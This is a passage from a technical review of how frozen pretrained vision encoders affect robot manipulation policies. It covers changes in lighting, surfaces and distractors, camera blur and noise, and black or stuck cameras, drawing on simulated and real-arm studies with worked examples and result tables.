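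Almost all these comparisons were run in simulation, while the encoders were trained mainly on photographs, so rendering may explain part of the loss from freezing. Zhang's experiment with real recordings makes it unlikely that rendering explains all of it. But none of these studies compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder on a real arm, so the loss on real robots could be smaller or larger than the table shows.

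### Freezing, pretraining or too little robot data

Three comparisons can identify the cause of a failure, which determines how to repair it. If fine-tuning the same encoder on the same data removes the failure, freezing was at least partly responsible. If switching to another frozen encoder removes it, the fault lies in the original encoder's pretraining. If training on more varied demonstrations removes it while the encoder stays frozen, the robot data were too narrow.

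The features lack detail near contact mainly because of pretraining, and freezing makes that permanent. Fine-tuning removed much of the loss in CoRP, and training the encoder on robot actions before freezing it removed much of the loss in Zhang's experiments. More demonstrations would help only if the frozen features for "above the glass" and "touching the glass" differ at least slightly.

Dependence on the background has a different cause, which is too little variety in the robot data. If every demonstration takes place on one table, nothing in the training data distinguishes the table from the task. A trainable encoder can learn features that depend on the table, as the fully fine-tuned policies of Jones and colleagues seem to have done. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but the head can still base its actions on the features of the tabletop, as Tsagkas and colleagues observed.

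OpenVLA loses ability to recognize signs and symbols because it is fine-tuned on narrow data, so freezing the encoder should reduce the loss. Freezing can't prevent it altogether, because the layers that connect images to words continue to change. A team that freezes the encoder to preserve a robot's recognition of warning signs would still have to test that recognition after training the policy.

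## Changes in lighting, background and clutter

A new tablecloth changes the camera image and therefore the features, even though the robot should still pick up a cup the same way. If every demonstration used the old tablecloth, the policy head may respond to the new features as though the cup had moved.

### How a new lamp can misdirect the arm

Suppose one feature, z₁, rises by 0.1 for every centimetre the cup moves to the right. The head learns from the demonstrations to move the gripper 1 cm further right for each 0.1 increase in z₁. The same feature also rises when the right side of the table gets brighter. The lamp was the same in every demonstration, so training never penalised the head for relying on z₁. If someone then puts a second lamp on the right and z₁ rises by 0.3, the gripper closes 3 cm to the right of the cup. If the lighting had varied between demonstrations, z₁ would have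 predicted the operator's movements less well, and the head would have learned to rely more on other features.

A simple inequality limits how large such an error can be. Let z be the features before the change and z′ the features after it, with the joint readings and the instruction held fixed. Then

‖g(z′, s, ℓ) − g(z, s, ℓ)‖ ≤ L ‖z′ − z‖

where L is the head's Lipschitz constant. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines it as the smallest number for which the inequality holds for every pair of inputs. In the lamp example L is 10 cm per unit of feature distance, so a change of 0.3 can shift the command by at most 3 cm. The lamp causes the full 3 cm because it moves the features in exactly the direction to which the head responds most. A change of 0.3 in a feature that the head ignores would have no effect.

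The bound is weaker for tasks that need precision. In the earlier example of the gripper above a glass, the head needed a rate of at least 300 mm per unit to distinguish a 3 mm gap from contact. With L = 300 mm per unit, the same feature change of 0.3 allows an error of up to 9 cm. A head can be both precise near contact and steady under a new lamp only if contact and lighting move the features in different directions, which depends largely on the encoder.

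Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, calculate an upper bound on L for a fully connected network by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then adjusting for the number of outputs. The bound is loose because, if one layer can stretch its input fourfold and the next fivefold, the product is 20 even if no input gets the full stretch from both. Wu and colleagues warn that a policy with a large constant isn't necessarily fragile. Forcing the constant down may also make the policy copy the demonstrations less accurately. The formula doesn't directly cover the transformer heads of most VLAs.

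Limiting a policy's Lipschitz constant can reduce its normal performance only slightly in easy tasks. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compared two policies for balancing a simulated pendulum. In normal conditions, the limited policy scored −157 and the unrestricted one scored −153. When the researchers disturbed the observations in the most harmful way they could find, only the limited policy kept the pendulum upright. Neither policy used a pretrained vision encoder.

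The other factor in the bound, ‖z′ − z‖, depends on the encoder. Jones and colleagues found that, across their frozen and fine-tuned encoders, policies tended to cope better with new scenes when disturbances to the image changed the encoder's output less.

### Fifteen frozen encoders in altered scenes

Much of the later work on this problem starts from a large simulated comparison by Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They froze 15 encoders and trained two-layer policy heads on each. The heads received joint readings as well as features, and learned each task from ten demonstrations. There were five kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave or turning a knob, and five tabletop tasks, such as hammering a nail or fitting a ring onto a peg.

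Each encoder had 60 policies, with three random seeds and two camera angles per task. The researchers tested every policy, without further training, in its training scene and in ten altered versions. The altered versions had different lighting, different textures on objects and surfaces, or one, three or nine household objects added as distractors. There were 9,000 evaluations in altered scenes.

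The four encoders designed for robots (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) had all learned from video of people handling objects. R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders in the training scenes, but the best of the four ranked only seventh of the 15 overall. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had learned from ImageNet photographs alone, yet it did better than R3M, VIP and the larger MVP under every type of change except distractors on the tabletop. The smaller MVP fell from 39.86% success in the training scenes to 6.63% in the altered ones.

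Burns and colleagues conclude that the way pretraining alters images matters more than whether the images have labels. DINO and MoCo learn to give an image similar features before and after changes in colour and blur, while MVP's pretraining used no such alterations. Training with these alterations should make features less sensitive to changes in lighting, although Parisi and colleagues found that colour changes alone produced worse features for control in most familiar settings. The alterations also don't fully explain the results, because DINOv2's pretraining included colour changes and blur and used far more images, but DINOv2 did worse than DINO in both familiar and altered scenes.

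The main comparison used only frozen encoders. In a smaller test in the simulated kitchen, the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on 25 demonstrations, and the ones not designed for manipulation still did better.

### Why attention to objects predicted success

Burns and colleagues found that, among vision transformers, the best predictor of success in altered scenes was how well the encoder's attention separated objects from their background, although nobody had trained the encoders to do this.

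A vision transformer computes its summary of an image partly as a weighted average over patches. In simplified form,

z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where vᵢ describes patch i and the attention weights αᵢ add up to one. Suppose a new tablecloth changes every background patch by 0.5 in the same direction. If 60% of the attention falls on the background, z changes by 0.3, and the head from the lamp example can miss by 3 cm. If only 10% falls there, z changes by 0.05 and the error is at most 5 mm. Real encoders are less tidy, because earlier layers have already mixed information between patches and the weights themselves can change with the scene.

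To score the separation, the researchers used the Jaccard index, the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the region the attention highlights and B is the object's labelled region. If A covers 100 pixels, B covers 80 and they share 60, their combined area is 120 pixels and J = 60/120 = 0.5. The researchers took the attention from the encoder's last block, averaged it over the attention heads (parallel sets of weights, unrelated to the policy head), and scored it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, so the score requires no robot data or policy training.

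The encoders with the highest Jaccard index still had the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew, even though an encoder that attends to objects might also attend to irrelevant ones. In one example, MVP's attention moved towards a box of sugar that the researchers had added.

Two better-known measures, ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, predicted little among vision transformers. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs that a simple classifier labels correctly from the frozen features. A classifier can score well partly by using the background, such as the water around a boat, so high accuracy doesn't show that the features are insensitive to the background. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape rather than texture when the two conflict, as in an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It measures which property of the object determines the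 label, so the tablecloth can still affect the features of an encoder with a strong shape bias.

The Jaccard result rests on ten vision transformers, but ImageNet accuracy and shape bias were tested on only seven of them because the necessary classifiers weren't available for the other three. One of those three was the MVP encoder that fell to 6.63%, and removing such an extreme case can weaken a correlation considerably. Shape bias also showed a promising link to robustness among ResNets, but only three ResNets had the required classifiers. The Jaccard index is a reasonable way to shortlist encoders, but ten cases can't establish a threshold above which a robot is safe.

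### Ten trials on a real robot

Burns and colleagues also tested policies on ALOHA, a two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. They compared the larger MVP with a MoCo encoder that was the same size and had a high segmentation score. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations, using four cameras. In the test, the light came from a different direction and the screwdriver lay in a different place. The MoCo policy succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the MVP policy in none.

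The 95% confidence intervals (calculated here by Wilson's method) overlap, at 17% to 69% for MoCo and 0% to 28% for MVP. If the two policies were equally good, the chance of a difference at least this large in either direction would be about 9% by Fisher's exact test. The result agrees in direction with the simulations but is weak evidence by itself.

The ALOHA trials are weak evidence, especially about frozen encoders. Burns and colleagues state that they froze the encoders in simulation, but for ALOHA they only describe choosing the encoder's "initialization" and then following the standard training procedure, which suggests that they fine-tuned it. They also changed the light and the screwdriver's position together, so the trials can't show which change caused the failures. Nor can the trials isolate the effect of segmentation, because two encoders differ in many other ways.

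The policies failed in different ways. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, whereas the MoCo policy usually reached it but then chose a poor grasp point.

### Teaching the policy head which patches to use

Even with a frozen encoder, engineers can change how much each patch counts. The trained attention layer described in the previous section does this. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues place it between the frozen encoder and the policy head. It computes the weights as

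αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where kᵢ is a trained transformation of patch i's features, d is its length and q is a trained query vector. Patches that match the query get large weights. Behaviour cloning adjusts the query and the transformations to reduce the error in the robot's actions, so patches that help to predict the demonstrator's movements gain weight and the others lose it.

The researchers tested 14 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. They then varied the brightness, position and direction of the lights and used 30 table textures. In familiar scenes, the attention layer raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. In altered scenes, it tripled success with several encoders. It didn't help with CLIP or an encoder trained to label images, probably because their pretraining focuses on the whole image.

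Two properties of the attention predicted success in altered scenes. The first was the share of attention on the robot arm and the task's objects, which had a correlation of 0.81 with success. The second was entropy, −Σ αᵢ log₂ αᵢ, which measures how widely the attention spreads. Attention spread evenly over 256 patches has an entropy of 8 bits, compared with 4 bits for 16 patches. Entropy had a correlation of −0.87 with success, so policies with more concentrated attention tended to be more robust. Engineers can calculate both measures from the original demonstrations alone, before anyone alters the scene. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success, because attention can also concentrate on the wrong object.

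Policies with and without the attention layer controlled a small real arm, the SO-101, to put a blue box in a tin. Both used a frozen DINOv3 encoder and 60 demonstrations without distractors. Each policy made 20 attempts in the familiar scene and 20 with up to seven everyday objects added, earning half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it. The added objects cut the score from 87.5% to 17.5% without the attention layer, but only from 85% to 75% with it. Without the layer, a single distractor was enough to prevent the robot from completing the task.

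In a smaller test, an industrial arm had to push an object across a table. With added distractors and changed lighting, the policy without the attention layer failed every time, usually missing the object, while the policy with the layer always succeeded. The whole test included only 16 attempts in altered scenes. Since the encoder was frozen in both versions, the difference comes from how the policy used the features. A poor result with a frozen encoder therefore doesn't prove that the encoder discarded the necessary information.

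### An added bulb, dimmed lamps and two distractors

Several frozen encoders have now been tested under the same changes on a real robot. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) present CAIP, an encoder trained to match images with the hand movements that follow them. They started from SigLIP 2 and trained it further on about 32,000 hours of video, nearly all of it first-person. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate policy for each task on a robot with two arms and five-fingered hands, usually from 200 demonstrations.

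For the altered scenes, the researchers compared CAIP with MVP and the vision encoder of Qwen3.5, a vision-language model. They added a bulb that cast shadows over the tabletop, dimmed the normal lighting, or placed a red book and a colourful toy tower among the task's objects. The table gives the average over three tasks: turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts.

| Frozen encoder | Original scene | Added bulb | Dimmed lighting | Two distractors |
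|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1% | 22.2% | 24.3% | 28.5% |
| MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 9.7% |
| CAIP | 81.3% | 51.4% | 43.1% | 52.8% |

MVP's score for dispensing soap fell from 93.8% to 8.3% when the researchers added the bulb. This supports the simulated results of Burns and colleagues better than the ALOHA trials do, because the encoder was definitely frozen and only one condition changed at a time. However, the MVP policy received a single vector per image, while the Qwen3.5 and CAIP policies received one for every patch. The researchers chose whichever format worked best for each encoder in the original scene, so some of MVP's fragility may come from the format.

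CAIP did best in every condition but still lost between a third and a half of its score. With the added bulb, it turned on the lamp in 3 of 12 trials, down from 9 of 12. Qwen3.5 lost a smaller share of its score under dimmed lighting and distractors, but its initial score was much lower. Pretraining on hand movements therefore seems to improve the policy overall but leave it sensitive to lighting.

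The percentages include partial credit for completing a stage in the soap and folding tasks, so they are not pure success rates. Each task had 12 trials per condition, too few for small differences between cells to be reliable. The researchers didn't test DINOv2 or SigLIP in the altered scenes.

### Why surfaces can matter more than lighting

Most experiments alter several things at once or use different tasks for different changes. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) changed one visual factor at a time in five simulated houses, keeping the floor plan and all object positions the same. A simulated robot had to find a particular object, such as a bed, from 25 fixed starting positions.

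The researchers compared eight kinds of navigation policy, six of which are in the table, and trained each kind five times in each house. PPO learns directly from trial and reward, while TD-MPC2 also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead. MAE and I-JEPA are encoders that learn by predicting hidden parts of an image.

| Policy | Encoder | Original house | Clutter | Lighting | Sky | Surfaces |
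|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trained from scratch | 94% | 93% | 93% | 75% | 59% |
| PPO with MAE | Frozen | 92% | 92% | 84% | 86% | 47% |
| PPO with I-JEPA | Frozen | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 53% |
| PPO with DINOv2 | Frozen | 92% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 72% |
| TD-MPC2 | Trained from scratch | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% | 75% |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | Frozen | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 89% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that frozen DINOv2 features removed much of the sensitivity to lighting, sky and object appearance. However, PPO was barely sensitive to lighting even with an encoder trained from scratch, losing only one point. DINOv2 helped more clearly under a new sky, which also changes the colour of the light indoors. In that test, PPO reached 91% with DINOv2 and 75% without it.

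New materials on walls, floors and ceilings hurt all six policies more than any other change in the table. DINOv2 reduced the performance loss but didn't eliminate it. Frozen MAE features did no better than an encoder trained from scratch. Their average was lower, but results varied widely between training runs. Freezing an encoder therefore doesn't protect a policy by itself, because the result depends on which encoder is used.

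Surfaces fill most of the camera's view, so repainting them changes many patches at once. But the size of an image change is a poor guide to its danger. When PPO's encoder was trained from scratch, replacing the target object with another of the same type cut the success rate from 94% to 58%, though it barely altered the overall colours. New lighting changed the colours about five times as much and had almost no effect on success. The sensitivity bound depends on how far the features move in directions that affect the action, which pixel statistics don't measure.

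Testing each factor separately isn't sufficient, because the separate losses can add up to more or less than the loss when all the factors change together. For PPO trained from scratch, the losses from five single changes added up to 94 percentage points, but making all five changes together caused a loss of 64. For TD-MPC2 trained from scratch, the single losses added up to 34 points, and the combined loss was 45.

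The study used only one alternative set of surfaces in each house, and the average loss ranged from 9 points in one house to 58 in another. The target also stayed in the same place, so the policies may have used the original walls and floors as landmarks. Clutter, which here meant a few small objects on furniture, may matter less to a robot crossing a room than to an arm reaching between objects.

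On real arms, a new surface also reduced success more than new lighting did. *Mask World Model* (2026) trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task and then changed one aspect of the scene, with 20 trials for each of four tasks. Its proposed policy succeeded in 56.3% of trials under new lighting and 27.5% with a new tablecloth. An existing policy, GE-ACT, succeeded in only 3.8% with the new tablecloth. By contrast, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for policies that handle many tasks, reports success rates of 90% to 100% under large lighting changes and a loss of less than five percentage points with new backgrounds and tables. Both studies compare complete policies, so neither isolates the effect of freezing the vision features. Varied training data could explain the small losses in *RoboLab*, but its sensitivity test covered only two basic tasks.

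### Room light is not image brightness

Simulated lighting changes alter the image directly, but a real robot's camera can remove much of a lighting change before the image reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) measured how much of the change the camera removed on an SO-101 arm that had to put a green ball in a basket.

Four policies learned the task from the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux, a typical level for a bright office. Each then made ten attempts at about 519 lux and ten at about 45 lux. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19.

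The policies may have coped because the images they received were not much darker. Although the room light had fallen by a factor of 11.5, the recorded video was only 3% darker from the fixed camera and 19% darker from the wrist camera. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which collects light for longer when a scene is dark. Cowling infers that this compensated for most of the dimming but did not run a comparison with fixed exposure. The results therefore don't show that the policies could cope with dark images.

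The experiment also provides little evidence about frozen encoders. One policy's encoder was trained from scratch, and another's started from ImageNet weights. Cowling fine-tuned the other two policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, from pretrained VLAs. SmolVLA's encoder normally stays frozen during fine-tuning, but Cowling doesn't specify whether it did here. SmolVLA succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts in normal light, so its success rate couldn't fall much further.

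Matching the room's brightness to the demonstrations didn't guarantee matching images. In normal light, the fixed camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training recordings, while its low-light images were close to the recordings in colour. Cowling therefore recommends recording the camera settings and comparing the images themselves with the training data. Changing a setting after training, even to correct a mistake, can introduce a new distribution shift.

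The camera may also explain some of the disagreement about lighting in earlier work. Cowling notes that lighting was among the most damaging changes in one simulated benchmark but among the easier ones in a study on a real robot. In LIBERO-Plus, another simulated benchmark, lighting did much less damage than a change of camera angle. Automatic exposure adjusts the brightness of the whole image, so it can compensate for a dim room but can't remove a shadow, a reflection or a patterned tablecloth. It can also add blur, because a longer exposure records more movement, although Cowling found no evidence of this at 45 lux.

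Cowling advises testing a policy's own tolerance of darkness with the camera's exposure locked at the setting used for training. If the robot will work with automatic exposure, engineers also need to test it in that mode, with shadows and bright reflections as well as dim light.

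## Blur, sensor noise and failed cameras

Several faults arise in the camera while the scene stays the same, including the blur that a long exposure can add. Most of these faults remove detail from the features. A stuck camera keeps sending an old image with all its detail intact, but in simulation it caused far more hard contact than a camera that went black.

### How each fault changes the patch features

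Motion blur smears each point of the scene into a line. For a wrist camera that moves sideways at speed v, the smear covers about

b = F v t / Z

pixels, where t is the exposure time, Z the distance to the object and F the focal length in pixels. Suppose F is 200, the arm moves at 0.2 m/s and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds. An object 40 cm away then smears over 2 pixels, and an object 8 cm away over 10, most of the width of a 14-pixel patch. Blur is therefore worst when the arm moves fast or has almost reached its target.

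In the earlier example of the gripper above a glass, the gap separating "move" from "stop" was little more than one pixel wide. Ten pixels of motion blur across that gap reduce its contrast to about a tenth. If the difference between the two scenes' features shrinks in proportion, the policy head needs ten times the sensitivity to tell them apart, and training on sharp images doesn't provide it. Arms usually slow down before contact, which reduces the blur somewhat.

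Defocus spreads each point into a disc, so detail is lost in every direction, and the blur remains when the arm stops. If a wrist camera's focus is fixed on the tabletop, an object blurs as it gets close to the camera, just before contact.

Sensor noise adds a random value to each pixel. The encoder's first layer computes weighted sums over a patch, and noise affects sums that average many pixels less than sums that compare neighbouring ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 brightness levels, on a scale of 255, shifts the average of a 196-pixel patch by less than one level but the difference between two neighbouring pixels by about 18, so coarse shapes survive better than fine edges. Because the noise changes from frame to frame, it tends to make the robot's commands jitter rather than drift in one direction.

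JPEG compression divides the image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the fine variation within each one. Strong compression erases thin edges and adds false edges where the squares meet.

A black image gives every patch the same input, so the features stay the same whatever happens in front of the lens, and they match nothing in the demonstrations. A stuck camera keeps sending the same normal image, which produces ordinary features, so the fault can't be detected from any single image. Suppose a policy moves the gripper 1 cm per step towards a cup that is 10 cm away. With a live camera, it stops after ten steps because the image shows the gripper at the cup. With a stuck camera, the cup still appears 10 cm away, so the policy keeps moving and pushes the gripper into the cup on the eleventh step.

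Researchers often call a stuck camera "frozen". This has nothing to do with a frozen encoder, which still processes live images.

### From RobustNav to robot arms

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), the early benchmark for these faults, trained simulated robots to navigate using clean images, then tested them in unfamiliar apartments with seven visual faults. The encoder was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but the main paper doesn't say whether it stayed frozen. The table shows five of the faults at full severity, with the encoder's accuracy in labelling ImageNet photographs for comparison.

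| Fault | ImageNet accuracy | Reaching given coordinates | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Low light | 35.8% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Motion blur | 10.1% | 95.7% | 10.6% |
| Defocus | 9.4% | 75.9% | 5.0% |
| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% | 9.0% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 19.7% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

Recognition accuracy did not reliably predict navigation success. Motion blur severely reduced labelling accuracy but hardly affected robots heading for known coordinates, because a position sensor guided them. For robots that had to recognise an object, the success rate fell by about two thirds. Corrupted images also led to more collisions, and robots looking for an object stopped in the wrong place more often. Adding an undamaged depth sensor kept success above 98% in the coordinate task under all five faults.

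Later benchmarks tested robot arms. LIBERO-Plus added blur and fog to the LIBERO tasks. For π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, *SGMR* (2026) lists a success rate of 86.4% under these faults, compared with 96.9% on the unaltered tasks. OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 15.2%. In *SGMR*, training π0.5 to match the features of a separate, frozen segmentation model raised its success under visual noise from 79% to 93%, but lowered its success from 76% to 61% when the arm started in an unfamiliar position.

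The newest tests change the fault during the task, count physical damage as well as failures, or make one camera disagree with another.

### Strong blur and dark images on a real arm

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, fine-tuned all of π0.5, including the encoder, on 193 demonstrations with a Piper arm. They then compared the policy's predicted actions for clean and corrupted versions of the same camera frames. Rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed the error in the predicted joint angles by at most 8%, even at full strength. Motion blur raised the error by 15% at a fifth of full strength and by 134% at full strength. Severe darkening with noise raised it by 117%.

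When the policy controlled the arm with clean images, it put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster in all 40 trials. With motion blur at 60% of full strength, it succeeded in 3 of 40. In a dim room with added noise, it failed every time. Cowling's cameras had compensated for most of the dimming, but here the images had a mean brightness of only 15 to 19 out of 255 before the noise was added, compared with about 128 in normal light. With artificial darkening to 28% of normal brightness, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

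The blur in this test was extreme, smearing each point over about 45 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image by the published formula. With the focal length and exposure assumed above, a wrist camera 8 cm from an object would have to move at 0.9 m/s to produce this much blur. The researchers also chose a new random direction for every frame and blurred both cameras equally, whereas real arm movement would leave a fixed camera's background sharp. Ordinary blur may therefore cause far fewer failures, though an average over whole episodes could hide errors in the last moments before contact.

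Fang and colleagues also trained a separate network to repair the images before they reach the policy. This raised success to 35 of 40 trials under blur and 33 of 40 in the dim room. The repair network had trained on the same kind of artificial blur, which gave it an advantage in the blur trials. In simulations with another controller, they tested six faults that the network had not trained on, and defocus remained the most harmful.

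### When the image degrades midway through a task

A lens can fog up or the lights can fail while the arm is holding something. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, started simulated tasks with clean images and introduced blur or fog between 30% and 70% of the way through. Average success fell from 71.5% to 43.9% for SmolVLA and from 81.5% to 58.7% for GR00T N1.7. The researchers don't specify whether the policies' encoders were frozen.

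SmolVLA's success rate was 25% under blur that was equal in all directions, which resembles defocus, and 63% under motion blur. Earlier faults also did more harm than later ones. SmolVLA succeeded in 33.5% of episodes when the fault began a tenth of the way through and in 53.9% when it began three quarters of the way through. Even the later fault lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points compared with episodes without a fault.

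The real-robot trials used SmolVLA with a frozen vision encoder on an SO-101 arm. With clean images, the policy completed 30 of 60 trials across three tasks. When a fault began about 30% of the way through a trial, the policy completed 2 of 60 under uniform blur, 3 under fog, 10 with the room lights off and 6 with a mesh over the overhead camera. The trials did not include a version with a fine-tuned encoder, so they show that a policy with a frozen encoder can be fragile but not how much freezing contributes.

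Lee and colleagues propose a method called SALT, which uses the actions that the robot had planned but not yet carried out. In simulation, SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and executes eight before it looks again, so 42 remain. Just after a fault begins, those 42 actions still come from a clean image. SALT treats them as the correct answer for the same moments, takes five training steps that pull the new prediction towards them, and then computes the actions again. It repeats this at each new prediction. With SmolVLA, it adjusts only 2,560 scaling factors in the policy head and leaves the encoder unchanged. (In the paper's tables, "Frozen" means the policy without SALT.)

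In simulation, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success under these faults by about nine percentage points, to 53.2%, and GR00T's by about seven, to 66.0%. On the real arm, it raised the number of completed trials across the four faults from 21 to 47 out of 240. SALT had almost no effect when the images were bad from the start, because there was no earlier plan based on a clean image.

The method also introduces risks. The robot has to wait for each update of SmolVLA, which takes about 0.56 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for an ordinary prediction. The trigger fired in 26.5% of SmolVLA's clean episodes, and with GR00T it missed most cases of motion blur and fog. An old plan can also be wrong if someone moves the object just as the image degrades. Lee and colleagues measured completed tasks and subgoals, but not whether SALT reduces collisions.

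### What a robot does when a camera goes black or gets stuck

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how a robot affects its surroundings when a camera fails. A simulated Franka Panda arm performed LIBERO tasks using a scene camera and a wrist camera. One camera either went black or froze on the image from the moment of the fault, while the other kept working.

The tests covered two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Fine-tuning updated every parameter of π0.5. In GR00T N1.7, it updated the modules that generate actions, the layer that connects them to the rest of the model, and some normalization and linear layers, while the vision encoder and the language model stayed frozen. Each model had one version trained with proprioception and one trained without it.

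The fault began either with the first image or after the gripper had closed. The gripper counted as closed once the gap between its fingers had stayed below 2 cm for three steps, which could happen even when it was empty. The fault then began up to half a second later.

| Measure | What counts | Reported as |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with other objects | The robot touches something other than the target or the table | Share of time steps |
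| Displaced objects | Another movable object stays more than 2 cm from its original place for six steps | Share of episodes |
| Sustained high force | Contact force exceeds 100 newtons for at least five steps (0.25 seconds) | Share of episodes |
| Excess joint speed | Any arm joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit | Share of episodes |
| Near a joint limit | Joint 2 or 7 comes within 0.05 of a limit on a normalized scale | Share of episodes |
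| Drop | The robot lifts the target, both fingers lose contact, and the target falls more than 5 cm in 0.1 seconds | Share of episodes |

The force reading includes contact between parts of the robot, and the simulator recorded it only 20 times per second, so it can miss short impacts. Some intended contact, such as with the object's destination, also counts as contact with other objects.

The next table shows the results for policies with proprioception when the fault began with the first image. Each row covers 150 episodes.

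| Policy | Camera fault | Success | Sustained high force | Excess joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, all parameters fine-tuned | None | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Scene camera black | 23.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| | Scene camera stuck | 2.7% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| | Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Wrist camera stuck | 0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| GR00T, encoder and language model frozen | None | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
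| | Scene camera black | 44.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | Scene camera stuck | 7.3% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| | Wrist camera black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| | Wrist camera stuck | 0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |

π0.5 failed most of the time with either wrist-camera fault, but it disturbed other objects far more often when the camera was stuck than when it was black. It displaced them in 42.7% of episodes with a stuck camera, compared with 5.3% with a black one, and was in contact with them for 19.5% of time steps, compared with 1.4%. The gap was already large in the first 105 steps, when π0.5 displaced objects in 23.3% of episodes with a stuck camera and 2% with a black one. The extra time for collisions in failed episodes, which run longer, therefore explains little of the difference.

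When the wrist camera is stuck, the robot starts with a sensible movement and continues as if nothing had changed, which helps to explain the damage. During the first second, its commands pointed in almost the same direction as commands based on live images. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the two directions were almost unrelated.

Suh and colleagues suggest that black images may suppress movement and so limit contact. In most conditions, the policies gave smaller movement commands with a black camera than with a stuck one. But π0.5 with proprioception gave commands of about the same average size under both wrist-camera faults, so smaller movements can't explain the difference in contact there.

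The same pattern appeared in GR00T, which has a frozen encoder, and in π0.5, which has a fine-tuned one. This comparison can't show whether freezing the encoder makes a camera fault more or less dangerous, because the two models differ in too many other ways and each policy came from a single training run.

Faults that began after the gripper had closed were less harmful overall, but a stuck scene camera still reduced success to 6.7% for π0.5 and 9.3% for GR00T. Both policies dropped the object more often with a black wrist camera than with a stuck one (4.0% against 2.0% of episodes for π0.5, and 6.7% against 4.0% for GR00T). These differences are three and four episodes out of 150 and could be due to chance.

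### What joint readings can and cannot replace

Without proprioception, the difference in drop rates between a black and a stuck wrist camera was much larger. When the camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes and GR00T in 42.7%. With a stuck camera, both dropped it in 6.7%. When the camera was black from the start, these policies often closed the gripper too early, and neither completed any task.

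Joint readings can replace a camera's view of the robot, but not its view of the objects. One experiment ran the policy π0.5 with parts of one camera's image erased and the physical scene unchanged. With the arm's links and the gripper's palm erased from the scene camera's view, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without joint readings and 63.3% with them. With the objects erased from the wrist camera's view, it succeeded in only 2.7% either way, although the scene camera still showed them.

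Proprioception can also make a stuck camera more harmful. With the wrist camera stuck from the start, π0.5 displaced other objects in 42.7% of episodes when it received joint readings and in 37.3% when it did not.

Trials on a real WidowX arm, in which π0.5 had to put a block in a bowl, partly supported these findings. With joint readings, it succeeded in 10 of 10 normal trials, 9 of 10 with a black scene camera and 5 of 10 with a stuck one, but it failed every trial with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it should not have. Without joint readings, it failed every trial with a scene-camera fault. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between 9 successes and 5 could be due to chance. The real arm also did not consistently move toward its joint limits as the simulated arm did. The paper states that the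 simulated π0.5 was fully fine-tuned but doesn't say whether the WidowX version was.

### Repairs that increased unintended contact

One remedy is to include the fault in training. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with a black one in 20% of training samples. When the scene camera's image was black, the success rate rose from 22% to 94% for π0.5 and from 44.7% to 99.3% for GR00T. The GR00T result suggests that this remedy can work with a frozen encoder, because a black image has distinctive features that the trained layers can learn to handle.

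In π0.5, most of the improvement from retraining came from the language model. Copying only the retrained language model into the original policy raised success to 90%, while copying only the retrained vision encoder and its connecting layer raised it to 38%.

The training helped less with a stuck camera, whose features look normal. π0.5's success rate rose from 2.7% to 53% with a stuck scene camera and from 0% to 30% with a stuck wrist camera. With a stuck wrist camera and no proprioception, the training reduced excess joint speed from 2.9% to 0.4% of time steps but increased contact with other objects from 5.9% to 10.0%.

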